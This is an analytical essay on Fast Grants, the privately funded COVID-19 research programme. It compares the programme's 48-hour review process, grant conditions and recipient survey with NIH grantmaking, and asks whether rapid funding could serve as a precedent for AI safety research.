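# Fast Grants and rapid science funding as a precedent for AI safety

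## How research grants are usually decided, and why speed became an issue in 2020

Fast Grants was a privately funded programme that paid for research on COVID-19. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu launched it in April 2020 and ran it from the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. The application took less than half an hour to fill in, and they promised a decision within 48 hours. *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023) reports that Fast Grants had given all of its money, more than $50 million, to over 260 projects by January 2022.

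A Fast Grant is a rapid grant, meaning a research grant that the funder aims to decide on within days or weeks, based on a short application. Most research grants take far longer. In American medical research, a scientist usually waits most of a year for one. Some of that time goes to checks that a faster funder would have to drop or do differently.

### An application to the National Institutes of Health

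The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency. It awards over $30 billion a year in grants to outside researchers, making it the country's largest single source of science funding, according to *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, a Federation of American Scientists memo in favour of quicker grants. Its institutes and centres run their own grant programmes. A virologist would normally apply to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

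The applicant is a principal investigator, a scientist who runs a laboratory or research programme and answers for its grants, such as a professor in charge of a virology laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an application for the R01, NIH's traditional research grant, takes more than three months to write. NIAID's *Understand Standard Due Dates & Review Cycles* lists 5 February, 5 June and 5 October as the due dates for new applications, so a virologist who has an idea in mid-February must wait for the June round, even if the proposal is ready sooner.

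NIH staff check the application and send it to a panel for peer review, in which other researchers in the field judge the proposal. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the current procedure. At least three panel members write critiques and score the application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel generally discusses the better-scoring half of its applications. Every member then scores each application discussed, including members who wrote no critique, and the average of these scores becomes the application's overall score.

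NIH relies mainly on peer review to screen out weak science. An applicant's friends and rivals could do the most damage at this stage, so many of the rules are meant to limit their influence. According to a 2013 NIH guide, reviewers sign conflict-of-interest forms before and after the meeting and may judge an application only by published criteria. Nobody may take part in both rounds of review for the same application. Applicants may appeal if they can document bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of expertise among the reviewers or a factual error.

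The scores and critiques then go to programme officers, the NIH employees who oversee grants in a particular field and advise applicants. They compare the reviews with the institute's priorities and propose a funding plan to its leaders. NIH bars them from sitting on the panels to keep judgements of scientific merit separate from funding decisions.

The application then goes to the institute's advisory council, a body of scientists and members of the public. Federal law requires both rounds of review, according to NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process*, so the agency could not skip one to save time. NIH staff explained on the agency's podcast that the council approves most applications as a group and discusses only the few that raise a particular issue. For example, the council looks for overlap when an investigator already holds more than $1 million in active grants, so that the government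 does not pay twice for the same work. If an application scores well and raises no concerns, three council members can clear it weeks before the full meeting, according to NIAID's *Second-Level Review*.

Even then, the virologist is not guaranteed any money, because the council only advises and the institute's director decides. Before an award, staff check for financial conflicts of interest, duplicated budgets and compliance with the rules on human participants, animals and biohazards, as NIH (2026) explained to applicants who had complained about the wait. Unsuccessful applicants generally receive an automated message about 14 months after the council meeting.

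### How long it takes

A funder's turnaround time is the time from submitting an application to a decision. If the virologist applies on 5 June and hears back on 5 February, the turnaround time is eight months. The time until the money arrives is a separate figure. In June 2021, the founders of Fast Grants published a retrospective with a16z, a venture capital firm, that put NIH's turnaround time at 200 to 600 days and attributed the figure to NIH. They probably meant NIAID's guidance that an award typically takes 8 to 20 months from the deadline, or roughly 240 to 610 days. NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates* gave the same range in December 2020.

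The founders' figure of 200 to 600 days somewhat overstates the time to a decision, because NIAID counts up to the award. The upper end is also unusual, since NIAID's *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date* gives 10 to 12 months as the normal interval between submission and the start of a project. But the range probably understates how long a scientist with a new idea goes without money for it, because it leaves out the months of writing and covers only applications that succeed at the first attempt. NIAID tells applicants to assume that they will have to resubmit.

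Much of this time is spent waiting for a meeting. According to NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*, the panel meets four or five months after the deadline and the full council meets at about seven months. A panel typically meets only three times a year, for a day or two. The Federation of American Scientists proposed monthly online meetings instead, and estimated that they would cut the review of one smaller type of grant from at least nine months to two or three. This is only a projection, but it suggests that a funder could save a good deal of time by holding meetings more often while keeping expert review.

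About half of NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a cut-off score that settled most funding decisions. NIH (2025) announced that from January 2026 its institutes would stop relying on paylines and would weigh reviews alongside priorities, geography and career stage. This gave officials more discretion. In KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power*, the NIH programme officer Jenna Norton warns that political appointees could now make the final decision. An agency spokesperson answered that peer review would remain the cornerstone of its decisions. Private rapid funders rely much more on personal discretion than NIH does, and the worry about favouritism applies to them too.

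The number of applications awaiting review has meanwhile grown. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reported more than 35,000 applications under review for a single council round and told most panels to discuss only 30 to 35 per cent of the applications assigned to them.

### Cowen's earlier programme

Cowen objected to slow, many-layered grantmaking well before the pandemic. In 2018 he started Emergent Ventures, a programme of grants and fellowships for unusual projects, at the Mercatus Center, where he was faculty director. The investor Peter Thiel's foundation gave the first $1 million, according to the Mercatus Center (2018). Cowen's blog post *Emergent Ventures, a new project to help foment enlightenment* (Marginal Revolution, 2018) set out the terms. Proposals could be up to 1,500 words long. There was no screening committee, and Cowen said he would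 read every application himself, with help from referees. Recipients had to write a report of one or two pages after about a year.

In *Philanthropy “Pop-Ups,” Risk-Taking, and the Value of Small Bets*, Cowen argues that a proposal to a large foundation passes several members of staff before it reaches the person who decides. Any of them can stop it, and none is likely to advance a career by backing something strange or controversial, so only proposals that nobody objects to get through. Each application also costs the foundation a fixed amount to process, which makes small grants seem hardly worth the trouble. At Emergent Ventures, only one person could reject a proposal. Cowen expected most of its projects to fail and accepted that a single judge would make mistakes. He wanted more of American philanthropy to work this way, but not all of it.

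Cowen also promised to keep overhead to a minimum. Overhead is the share of grant money that the administering institution keeps for its running costs; at 3 per cent, it keeps $3,000 of a $100,000 grant.

Emergent Ventures comes close to what people in philanthropy call trust-based funding, in which the funder relies on its judgement of the person, lets the recipient change the plan and asks for little reporting. A fuller example is the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that Collison helped to launch in 2021. Stiffman reported that it funds scientists for eight years without tying the money to a project. Trust-based funding is not necessarily fast, since a funder could spend a year choosing a scientist before leaving the laboratory alone, and a funder that decides in two days could still require monthly receipts.

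Cowen also suggested expanding the method by adding more judges. He thought a single judge handling more and more applications would come to resemble an ordinary foundation, so donors should give, for example, $1 million to the psychologist Steven Pinker to hand out, and similar sums to other people with different tastes. This is close to regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement.

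Emergent Ventures was still small when the pandemic began. It had raised a little over $4.25 million by May 2019, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen’s Free-Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* (2019).

### Spring 2020

Fast Grants grew out of a five-minute call in March 2020 between Cowen and Collison, the chief executive of the online payments company Stripe. Both men already believed that scientific progress was slowing. Cowen had also been interested in pandemics for years, and had published a paper in 2005 on how the United States should prepare for one. The third founder, Hsu, was a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as Reason noted.

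The founders of Fast Grants are well-informed witnesses to what happened in spring 2020, but they had objected to ordinary science funding before the pandemic. Their call for applications, which Kiser (2020) forwarded to scientists in San Francisco on 8 April in *Another COVID-19-related Funding Opportunity*, began with the claim that science funding is "too slow in normal times".

The founders of Fast Grants say they called leading scientists as the first lockdowns began, expecting to hear that federal money was reaching researchers within days. Instead, they found that some of the world's foremost virologists and coronavirus researchers, who already had laboratories and staff, were waiting to learn whether they could redirect their existing grants to COVID-19.

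On 6 February 2020, two months before Fast Grants opened, NIH invited scientists who already had NIH grants to apply for extra money for coronavirus research, and began accepting applications the same day (*Notice of Special Interest (NOSI) regarding the Availability of Urgent Competitive Revisions*, 2020). NIAID's *Notice of Special Interest (NOSI) regarding the Availability of Emergency Competitive Revisions* (2020) replaced that notice on 25 March. According to guidance at UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, grant-holders first had to work out which of two procedures applied: a supplement if the new work fell within the scope of the existing grant, or a revision if it widened that scope.

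A funding route existed, but the complaint was that it took too long. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that repurposing a grant reportedly took several months. In Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, Cowen recounted that he and his colleagues had asked applicants about their other funding prospects, and many expected money in six months, or four if they were lucky. The founders' a16z retrospective quotes the Berkeley press office, which reported in May 2020 that NIH had not yet funded any of the many proposals Berkeley researchers had submitted since the pandemic began.

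This evidence is only suggestive. Cowen's poll was informal, and it surveyed Fast Grants applicants, who were probably more likely than other scientists to be short of money. Still, the accounts agree on a delay of months, which was serious in April 2020.

The value of a quick grant in such a case depends on what would have happened to the project without it. A private grant in April let a laboratory start six months sooner if federal money would have arrived in October, but if the laboratory would otherwise have given up the idea, the entire project happened because of the grant.

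The founders could launch Fast Grants quickly, about ten days after the idea, partly because Emergent Ventures already existed. In the Mercatus Center's *Mercatus’ Emergent Ventures Launches Fast Grants to Fight COVID-19*, Cowen presented the new programme as the same rapid review method applied to the pandemic, starting with over $10 million from donors.

Others were less sure how much the episode proved. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University who studies scientific organisations, told Stiffman that shielding scientists from bureaucracy might be useful within limits, but doubted that such private experiments would change science more broadly. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experiments but complained that attempts to improve science have mostly relied on good ideas and good intentions, without good evidence of whether they worked.

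### The comparison with AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Researchers might test whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, try to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, or draft rules for AI companies. These companies pay for their own safety teams, and some governments fund research, but much of the independent work depends on philanthropy. No law requires philanthropic funders to hold two rounds of review, so a handful of donors could set up a program like Fast Grants within weeks, as Cowen and Collison did. Many people in the field also believe that they have little time. But virologists in 2020 knew which virus they were fighting and had established laboratories, while AI safety funders often have to judge newcomers in a field where people disagree about which work is useful.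 Under what conditions does fast funding work, and does AI safety share them?

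## How Fast Grants took in, judged and paid for proposals

Fast Grants opened on 7 April 2020, about ten days after the founders had the idea. The application form was short, but the entry conditions were strict. According to the programme's website, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, an applicant had to be a principal investigator at an academic institution, already working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months, and in need of more money to finish it. Scientists outside the United States could also apply. Applicants could ask for $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers were to prefer cheap projects with quick results.

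Because of these conditions, reviewers mainly had to judge whether a project was promising and whether more money would speed it up. A university had already trusted each applicant to run a laboratory or research programme, and the work had already begun. In the a16z retrospective, the founders write that they excluded scientists who merely had ideas about how they could work on COVID-19. They made at least two exceptions to the academic rule, giving grants to the Center for Open Science and to Addgene, a non-profit that supplies laboratories with research materials.

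The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. Within a week they had 4,000 serious ones and almost no spam, and the total eventually passed 6,000.

Some applicants probably spent more than the advertised half-hour on the application. Silvana Konermann, the Stanford biochemist who led the reviewers, estimated that it took 30 minutes to an hour, according to *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours* (Piper, 2020). Loma Linda University (2020), in California, also added its own steps. It told its scientists to notify the grants office and discuss the project by phone with an associate vice president before filling in the form, and to send the office a copy afterwards.

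### From submission to decision

Cowen told an interviewer for the Mercatus Center that he had judged Emergent Ventures proposals at home, with a pen and piles of printed applications. That method could not handle 4,000 proposals in a week, so Fast Grants recruited about 20 volunteer reviewers from leading universities and laboratories, most of them early in their careers. Programmers at Stripe, Collison's company, wrote software that assigned proposals to reviewers and tracked their scores. The reviewers gave recommendations, and Cowen made the final decisions.

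Fast Grants' promise to answer within 48 hours applied only from 12 April, according to Business Insider's *A group of tech billionaires is funding 'fast grants'*. Piper reported that the team held back the first awards for five days so that reviewers could judge how strong the average application was. Otherwise, a reviewer might have backed the first good proposal to arrive and then found that hundreds of others were just as good.

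Cowen announced the first results on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). The team had made 40 awards on 15 April, worth about $7 million, and had turned down nearly 4,000 applications. It was also putting many applicants in touch with other funders, and Cowen expected those applicants to receive more than $5 million as a result.

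Borthwick (2022) gives one applicant's dates in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. Jonathan Maguire, a professor of paediatrics at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April to study COVID-19 in children and families, was approved on 16 April and received the money on 20 April. Approval took ten days, or four counting from 12 April, when the 48-hour promise took effect. Both figures exceed 48 hours, but two weeks from application to payment was still very quick by NIH's standards.

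### One or two strong supporters

At least three reviewers read every proposal that won a grant, but they did not have to agree. The founders wanted to find projects that at least one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding.

NIH panels, by contrast, rank proposals by their average score. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals on the NIH scale, where 1 is the best score and 9 is the worst. One proposal gets 1, 2 and 9, for an average of 4, and the other gets 3 from every reviewer, for an average of 3. A funder that ranks by average would prefer the second proposal, while one looking for strong supporters would prefer the first, because two reviewers loved it even though the third thought it worthless.

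Averaging therefore counts against proposals that divide opinion. The founders of Fast Grants wrote that they were much more worried about missing important work than about looking silly. That preference is reasonable when a bad grant loses only the money and the gains from a good one could be very large. Acting on it also gives a single reviewer more power to push through a friend's proposal or a pet theory.

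Fast Grants funded about 4 per cent of its applications, so reviewers must have used that power sparingly. If one enthusiastic reviewer out of three had always been enough to win a grant, each reviewer could have championed only about one proposal in 70 if they formed their opinions independently, or about one in 23 if they always agreed. In practice they may have championed more, because the money ran out while promising projects were still waiting.

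Public funders more often rank applications. An independent report for UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, describes the usual procedure worldwide, in which two or three outside experts review each application and a panel then ranks them. But some public funders also give weight to a lone supporter. According to the Research Council of Finland's *Review routes*, at least two people review every eligible application, and a rating of 5 or 6, the top of the scale, from any one of them is enough to send it to the panel. The panel then discusses it and ranks the best applications. At Fast Grants, a single supporter was sometimes enough to get a proposal funded.

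Konermann described the process to Piper as rigorous peer review that "was just accelerated". The founders were blunter in their retrospective, writing that the speed came from trying to identify promising projects quickly, without aiming for perfection or fairness. They doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions. They may be right, but they did not report checking this by having a second group of reviewers assess the same proposals with more time.

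### Payment and conditions

Fast Grants paid as quickly as a university could receive the money, usually within a week of the decision, according to *Fast Grants*, a page by The Audacious Project, one of the programme's donors. Applicants could choose whether the grant went to them or to their university.

Recipients could spend the money however they liked, as long as it went to COVID-19 research. They had to send a monthly update for six months, which could be a one-paragraph email. When they submitted a paper to a journal, they also had to post it on a preprint server, a public archive for papers that have not yet passed peer review. This let other scientists use the results without waiting for the journal. Fast Grants made no other claim on the intellectual property.

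The programme was therefore fast and also trusted scientists to change their plans, at least within its subject. A laboratory whose first approach was failing in May could switch to another without asking permission.

Fast Grants let universities take at most 10 per cent for indirect costs, and the Mercatus Center kept less than 3 per cent for running the programme, or less than $1.5 million on $50 million. Besides the reviewers, the programme had a staff of four, who each worked a few hours a week once it was set up.

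A new funder might struggle to match that figure. Stripe contributed the software, the reviewers volunteered, and the Mercatus Center already had staff and systems for paying Emergent Ventures grants quickly. Paying the reviewers would have made little difference, since even 800 hours at $100 an hour comes to only $80,000. Building the software and payment system from scratch could have cost more and would probably have taken longer than ten days.

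### The cost in time

The founders published rounded totals, from which one can estimate how much effort each grant took.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications funded | 260 ÷ 6,000 | 4.3 per cent |
| Mean grant | $50 million ÷ 260 | about $192,000 |
| Total reviewing time | 20 reviewers × 20 to 40 hours | 400 to 800 hours |
| Reviewing time per application | 400 to 800 hours ÷ 6,000 | 4 to 8 minutes |
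| Total applicant time | 6,000 × half an hour | 3,000 hours |
| Applicant time per grant | 3,000 hours ÷ 260 | 11 to 12 hours |

The mean grant was calculated as if Fast Grants gave away everything it raised; subtracting 3 per cent for the Mercatus Center lowers it to about $187,000. Early grants were somewhat smaller. The 40 awards of 15 April averaged $175,000, and the first 127, which came to about $21 million according to Inside Philanthropy, averaged $165,000. The John Templeton Foundation, another donor, counted over 175 grants and $43 million after nine months, which gives a mean of about $245,000. Its count was probably out of date, though, because Fast Grants had already reported 176 awards by 15 August 2020.

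The success rate rose as more money came in. On 15 April, Fast Grants had funded about 1 per cent of its applications. It closed to new applicants within a week of opening but kept making awards. Cowen reported 67 of them, worth more than $12 million, in Marginal Revolution's *Partial list of gift recipients from Fast Grants, Emergent Ventures, against Covid-19* (2020). In *Fast Grants update*, a little over two weeks after the idea for the programme, he counted more than 100, worth over $18 million. The first call eventually produced more than 130 awards, or just over 3 per cent of 4,000 applications. Many of the later awards must have gone to proposals that had been waiting for money, and Piper reported that the team was trying to raise more for the most promising projects it had left out, so the quick answer some applicants received was probably provisional.

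If the remaining 2,000 or so applications account for the remaining 130 grants, about 6 or 7 per cent of later applicants succeeded. Collison told Piper that the median application was very strong, so the low success rate mostly meant that there was too little money to fund them all. An easy application process also lowers the success rate, because more people apply.

Reviewers spent much more time on winning applications than on losing ones, so most applications got less than the average of 4 to 8 minutes. If the three reviewers of each winning proposal spent 20 minutes apiece on it, the 260 winners would have taken 260 hours. That would have left 140 to 540 hours for the other 5,740 applications, or about one and a half to six minutes each. A reviewer can tell in that time whether a proposal is relevant and whether the applicant has the right laboratory, but can hardly check a statistical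 plan or look up earlier work. The estimate also relies on the founders' recollection that each reviewer gave "perhaps" 20 to 40 hours.

If the form took a full hour, as Konermann thought it might, applicants spent about 6,000 hours, or 23 for each grant made. Internal university procedures like those at Loma Linda would add to that. This is still very little time, and a rejected applicant had typically spent no more than a morning applying. Piper put the success rate at NIH at about 20 per cent. At that rate, each NIH application would have to take less than two and a half hours to match the 11 to 12 applicant hours per award at Fast Grants. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an R01 application takes over three months to write. Those months are not all full-time work, and an R01 usually pays for several years of research, so a longer application makes more sense there.

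### What changed after the first call

Fast Grants had more applicants than it could fund. It spent its initial $12 million within about two weeks and stayed closed to new applications until 12 July, while the founders looked for more money. A scientist who was ready to apply on 1 May had to wait ten weeks for the second call, and Fast Grants' turnaround time does not include that wait.

The second call began with at least $20 million, some of it from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative that pools money from several donors. Fast Grants (2020) promised scientists an answer within 14 days, which was slower than in the first call. It said it would give priority to work already under way and likely to have an impact that year. It planned to stop taking applications once it had enough good ones to spend the money on. It later paused applications, again because so many qualified scientists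 had applied.

According to the website, the founders gave up the 48-hour limit because by July many of the obvious projects had started and the science had advanced, so a closer look at each proposal was more often worthwhile. They added in their retrospective that later grants often required them to examine the results of earlier ones. They could still approve urgent projects immediately. They also wrote that they would not recommend a 48-hour turnaround in all circumstances.

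This is a significant concession from people who set out to show that funders could move faster. In April, almost any competent laboratory already studying the virus was likely to be worth funding, and an extra week of review would mostly have delayed good projects. Three months later, reviewers had more to find out about each proposal and took up to two weeks, seven times as long as before, though this was still far faster than almost any alternative.

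Some grants also grew larger. In December 2021, George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* reported that the programme had sent nearly $4 million to the University of Washington and the California Institute of Technology for research on a vaccine against all coronaviruses. That averages nearly $2 million per university, about four times the original maximum grant. By then the programme had given out more than $54 million. Its later work had begun to look more like ordinary philanthropy, with large sums going to long-term research at institutions the founders already knew.

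### Why so much of the money went to leading universities

A large share of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions, with Berkeley, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UCSF among the main recipients, although the founders did not count an applicant's institution in the scoring. They had thought scientists at the top universities would quickly get plenty of money from elsewhere, and that Fast Grants would be most useful to people outside those universities.

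The programme's website names 112 recipients, of whom 30, or 27 per cent, worked at those four universities. The list is incomplete because recipients could choose not to appear on it, but those omissions are unlikely to explain the concentration. The list also includes scientists at less famous universities, such as Ohio University and the University of Kansas.

The founders' explanation is that scientists at top universities were short of money too. Many of them had little or no other funding for the work when they applied, which surprised the founders. In the programme's survey, a majority of recipients said the work would not have happened without the grant. The shortage explains why eminent scientists applied, but not why they won so often, since thousands of other applicants were also short of money.

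Sceptics of rapid grants have a different explanation, which Piper summarised at the time. When reviewers have only a few minutes, they cannot study the science closely, so they rely on vague signs of quality, such as a famous name or university. Even if a funder does not score prestige, its reviewers can still reward it, because a proposal from Stanford may seem more likely to succeed. Reviewers elsewhere tend to favour well-known institutions when they can see where the authors work. The reviewers at Fast Grants came from top universities and laboratories, and would have found it easiest to recognise good work by people they had heard of. Edward Mills of McMaster University, who received the largest grant, praised the programme to Borthwick for finding people with a history of being highly productive and investing in them. Scientists without such a history could object to that approach.

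Piper thought the criticism had some merit but also applied to slow review, where panels still favour prestige. If so, the concentration at Fast Grants isn't a reason to return to slow review, but it suggests that a short form and a quick decision may not be enough to open science funding to outsiders.

A third explanation, which probably accounts for some of the pattern, is the entry conditions. By April 2020, many laboratories had closed. Those already studying the new virus, with the necessary staff, safety facilities and patient samples, were likely to be at large research universities. Scientists also had to hear about the programme within days, so a research office that forwarded the call promptly, as UCSF's did, gave its scientists more time to apply.

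Separating these explanations would require knowing who applied, which the founders' retrospective does not report. If 27 per cent of applications also came from the four universities, the reviewers showed them no special favour. If only 5 per cent did, their scientists were about seven times as likely to succeed as everyone else. Even a large difference in success rates might only mean that those scientists had written better proposals, so the best test would be to have reviewers judge the same applications with the names and institutions removed.

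Donors tried to widen the range of people funded in two ways. The Audacious Project planned for the second call to be publicised specifically to women and scientists of colour, which could change who applied but not how reviewers judged them. The Thistledown Foundation, set up by Tobias Lütke of the software company Shopify and his wife, Fiona McKean, reserved $5 million for successful applicants in Canada and helped fund 23 grants there. Canadian institutions account for 22 of the 112 recipients named on the website. Reserving money has a more predictable effect than publicity, because reviewers have to find someone in the chosen group to fund.

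Favouritism is harder to rule out at Fast Grants than at NIH. The reviewers were anonymous, and the published rules, unlike NIH's, contain nothing about conflicts of interest. Patrick Hsu, one of the three founders, is on the list of recipients for a project at Berkeley on biomarkers of COVID-19. There is no evidence that he took part in that decision, and the project may well have deserved the money. But outsiders cannot check, whereas a public agency would have had to show how it excluded him from the decision.

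Holmes and Rubin (2022), in *Not so fast with fast funding*, accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic. They object to making its method a new standard for science, which they argue would seriously harm transparency and equity. A scientist whom Fast Grants overlooked in April 2020 could still apply to NIH. But if most funders decided in a few minutes based on track records, a scientist who missed a first grant would find it harder to build the record needed for a second.

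## What recipients said in the programme's survey

In the first half of 2021, about a year after the first awards, the founders of Fast Grants asked the scientists they had funded how much the grants had sped up their work and what they thought of research funding in general. The results are the main evidence that Fast Grants paid for research that would not otherwise have existed. But the survey was informal and run by the funder, and the founders drew a more modest conclusion from it than many people who have quoted it since.

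### Who answered

The founders reported the results in their a16z retrospective as percentages scattered through the text. They did not say how many people replied, and they published neither the questionnaire nor the data. In August 2021, Nature reportedly put the number of respondents at 80, which would be about 31 per cent of the 260 recipients.

If exactly 80 people had answered every question, the founders could not have arrived at 32 per cent by ordinary rounding, because 25 out of 80 rounds to 31 per cent and 26 out of 80 to 33. Nor could they have arrived at two of their other figures, 57 and 62 per cent. A total of 77 or 81 would fit all seven published percentages, as would any total of 100 or more. Eighty people may well have replied, with a few skipping some questions, but the number of respondents is unconfirmed and the calculations below depend on it.

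Public funders have been more open about similar surveys. UKRI included the response rates and survey questions in a review of its own COVID-19 funding (UKRI, 2022), and it hired an outside consultancy, Technopolis, for a later evaluation (UKRI, 2023). Fast Grants had four part-time staff, so an outside evaluation was perhaps too much to expect, but it could have posted the questionnaire online for almost nothing.

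### Whether the work depended on the grant

Sixty-four per cent of respondents said the work would not have happened without a Fast Grant. Another 32 per cent said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", roughly what the founders had hoped for.

Some accounts give 67 per cent instead of the founders' own figure of 64. Reason's *NIH Awarded More Than 56,000 Grants in 2020* quotes Nature as reporting that 67 per cent of recipients could not have done the research without the grant and that about a third said it saved them months. The two versions probably describe the same answers. The founders' figures leave 4 per cent of respondents who said something else, and excluding them raises the other two shares to 67 and 33 per cent. A few late replies could also explain the difference, which is too small to matter much.

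The missing replies are a much bigger problem. If 80 of the 260 recipients answered, about 51 of them said the work depended on the grant. The share for all 260 then depends heavily on how one assumes the other 180 would have answered.

| Share of the 180 non-respondents whose work depended on the grant | Resulting share of all 260 recipients |
|---|---|
| None | 20 per cent |
| 32 per cent (half the rate among respondents) | 42 per cent |
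| 44 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 64 per cent (the same rate as respondents) | 64 per cent |
| All | 89 per cent |

The first and last rows are unlikely extremes, but the 42 per cent in the second row is quite possible. A scientist whose project went well because of the grant has a good reason to spend ten minutes helping the funder, while one whose project achieved little may prefer not to reply. The bias could also run the other way if the scientists who most needed the money were too busy to answer. The claim that most recipients depended on their grants is true only if at least 44 per cent of the non-respondents did.

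Other surveys of scientists have had much higher response rates. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much of the country's basic research outside medicine, had a contractor survey everyone who won one of its competitively reviewed grants in the 2001 financial year. *Ruts in "The Royal Road"* (Shapley, 2002), an analysis of the written answers, reports that 91 per cent of the 5,793 scientists returned the questionnaire and that 4,989 of them gave enough answers to be useful. The same worst-case calculation gives a range 14 percentage points wide for that survey, compared with 69 for Fast Grants.

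A survey with a low response rate can still be informative if the researchers study the people who did not answer. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at major American research universities and randomly varied the rewards and reminders they sent. This changed how many people took part, which let them estimate and correct for non-response bias. They also compared the funding and publication records of respondents and non-respondents, which typically differed by about 5 per cent. The founders of Fast Grants could easily have compared respondents with non-respondents too, since they had every recipient's application, scores and grant size.

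Even if every recipient had replied, some doubt would have remained, because they were answering the people who had given them money. Few would want to tell a donor that the money had made no difference, especially if they hoped for more. NSF guaranteed its respondents anonymity, but the founders of Fast Grants do not mention whether they did.

The answer "wouldn't have happened" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody would ever have paid for the project, or that the laboratory could not have done it in 2020, when the results were most useful. John Bell, a Canadian cancer researcher who used his Fast Grant to work on a vaccine, told Borthwick that the research would have been impossible without the grant because he could not spend his cancer funding on COVID-19. His reason is specific and believable, and many other recipients had money with similar restrictions. But it only rules out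 Bell's existing grants, and he could only have guessed whether another funder would have stepped in by the autumn.

### How much time the grants saved

The founders wrote that most recipients might well have found the money elsewhere eventually, even though a majority had told them otherwise. Their "best judgment" was that the programme had accelerated some quite important work by perhaps six months, and they said they would consider Fast Grants a great success if this was right.

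The founders' estimate of six months is plausible, and it roughly matches how long many applicants had expected to wait for other money. But the founders knew about those expectations when they made the estimate, so the match is hardly independent support. The estimate also applies only to some of the work, so multiplying it by 260 grants would not give a total for the programme. The founders added that Fast Grants had not changed the timetable for vaccines, which mattered more than anything else in ending the emergency.

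If the founders are right, the 64 per cent mostly represents projects that would have gone ahead later without a Fast Grant. In a pandemic, a six-month delay could still make a project nearly worthless. A cheap test ready in August can help to reopen schools in September, while one ready the following February has missed the winter wave. When research would be just as useful a year later, saving six months is worth much less than making a project possible, so a funder in another field would need to know whether Fast Grants mostly sped projects up or made them possible.

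People who repeat the results have tended to leave out this caution. Cowen's own excerpt, in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, included the 64 per cent figure but not the passage about finding money elsewhere. Asparouhova, in *Understanding science funding in tech, 2011-2021*, wrote that for 64 per cent of respondents the work would not have happened "at all". In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Collison how public agencies had reacted to a retrospective comparing Fast Grants recipients with NIH or NSF recipients, although the founders' survey included no such comparison. Collison replied that he did not know, and did not mention any later evaluation.

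### What recipients thought of science funding

The rest of the survey was about the scientists' ordinary research. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Patrick Collison* (Klein 2022), Collison said that most of the recipients did not normally work on viruses and that they were broadly a cross-section of biology. But all of them had switched to a new subject within weeks or months and sent a proposal to a funder with no track record, so they were probably more restless than their colleagues.

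| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Spend more than a quarter of their time on grant applications | 57 per cent |
| Would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their funding freely | 78 per cent |
| Would become more ambitious | 81 per cent |
| Would work outside their usual field | 62 per cent |
| Would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely | 44 per cent |

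The 78 per cent figure has had the most influence. The founders had expected about a third of recipients to want to do something meaningfully different. According to Route Fifty's *Silicon Valley's New Obsession* (2022), the result made Collison certain that science needs more institutes that fund people instead of projects, and he later helped start the Arc Institute.

What the 78 per cent figure shows depends on how the question was worded, and accounts of the wording differ. According to the founders' retrospective, scientists were asked to imagine spending their existing funding without constraints. Collison gave Klein a similar version and stressed that the question was not about having more money. But Asparouhova quotes the question as referring to "unconstrained, permanent funding". A scientist with permanent funding would never have to apply for a grant again, which might change their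 research programme a great deal even if their old grants had no restrictions. If the question included the word "permanent", the figure combines the effect of being free to choose how to spend the money with the effect of having secure funding.

The scale was also crude. Collison recalled three options, roughly "not much or not at all", "a little" and "a lot". A biologist who would move a third of the laboratory to a new topic has to choose between "a little" and "a lot", and many would choose "a lot".

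It is also easy to say that one would be more ambitious. The shares in the table add up to far more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently agree to several changes without giving anything up. They were least likely to agree to the most uncomfortable option, pursuing ideas that colleagues consider unlikely. The founders argue that NIH's reliance on consensus discourages such ideas, but more than half of the respondents did not say they would pursue more of them if free to.

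Myers and Tham offered each professor a hypothetical grant of a random size and length, usable for any research, and asked how it would change their strategy. Realistic changes in the grant, of about 15 to 30 per cent, shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. All of the hypothetical grants were unrestricted, so the experiment could not show what happens when a funder removes restrictions, and it does not contradict the Fast Grants survey. But the results do suggest that funders should be careful about expecting bolder science from changing a grant's terms. Myers and Tham concluded that such changes matter more for which researchers apply than for what they do with the money.

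The figure for time spent on applications is also less certain than it looks. Collison told Klein that recipients reported spending around 40 per cent of their time on grant administration, which covers more than writing applications. If he was referring to the same survey answers, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Since 43 per cent of respondents did not report spending more than a quarter of their time on grants, the other 57 per cent would have to spend over half of theirs, on average, for the overall average to reach 40 per cent. Collison was speaking from memory, so the published 57 per cent is the safer figure.

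Recipients gave existing science funders an average of 5 out of 10 for their response to the pandemic. They gave an average of 9 when asked how much the pandemic had changed their view of how quickly things can happen in science. The founders took this as a sign of optimism.

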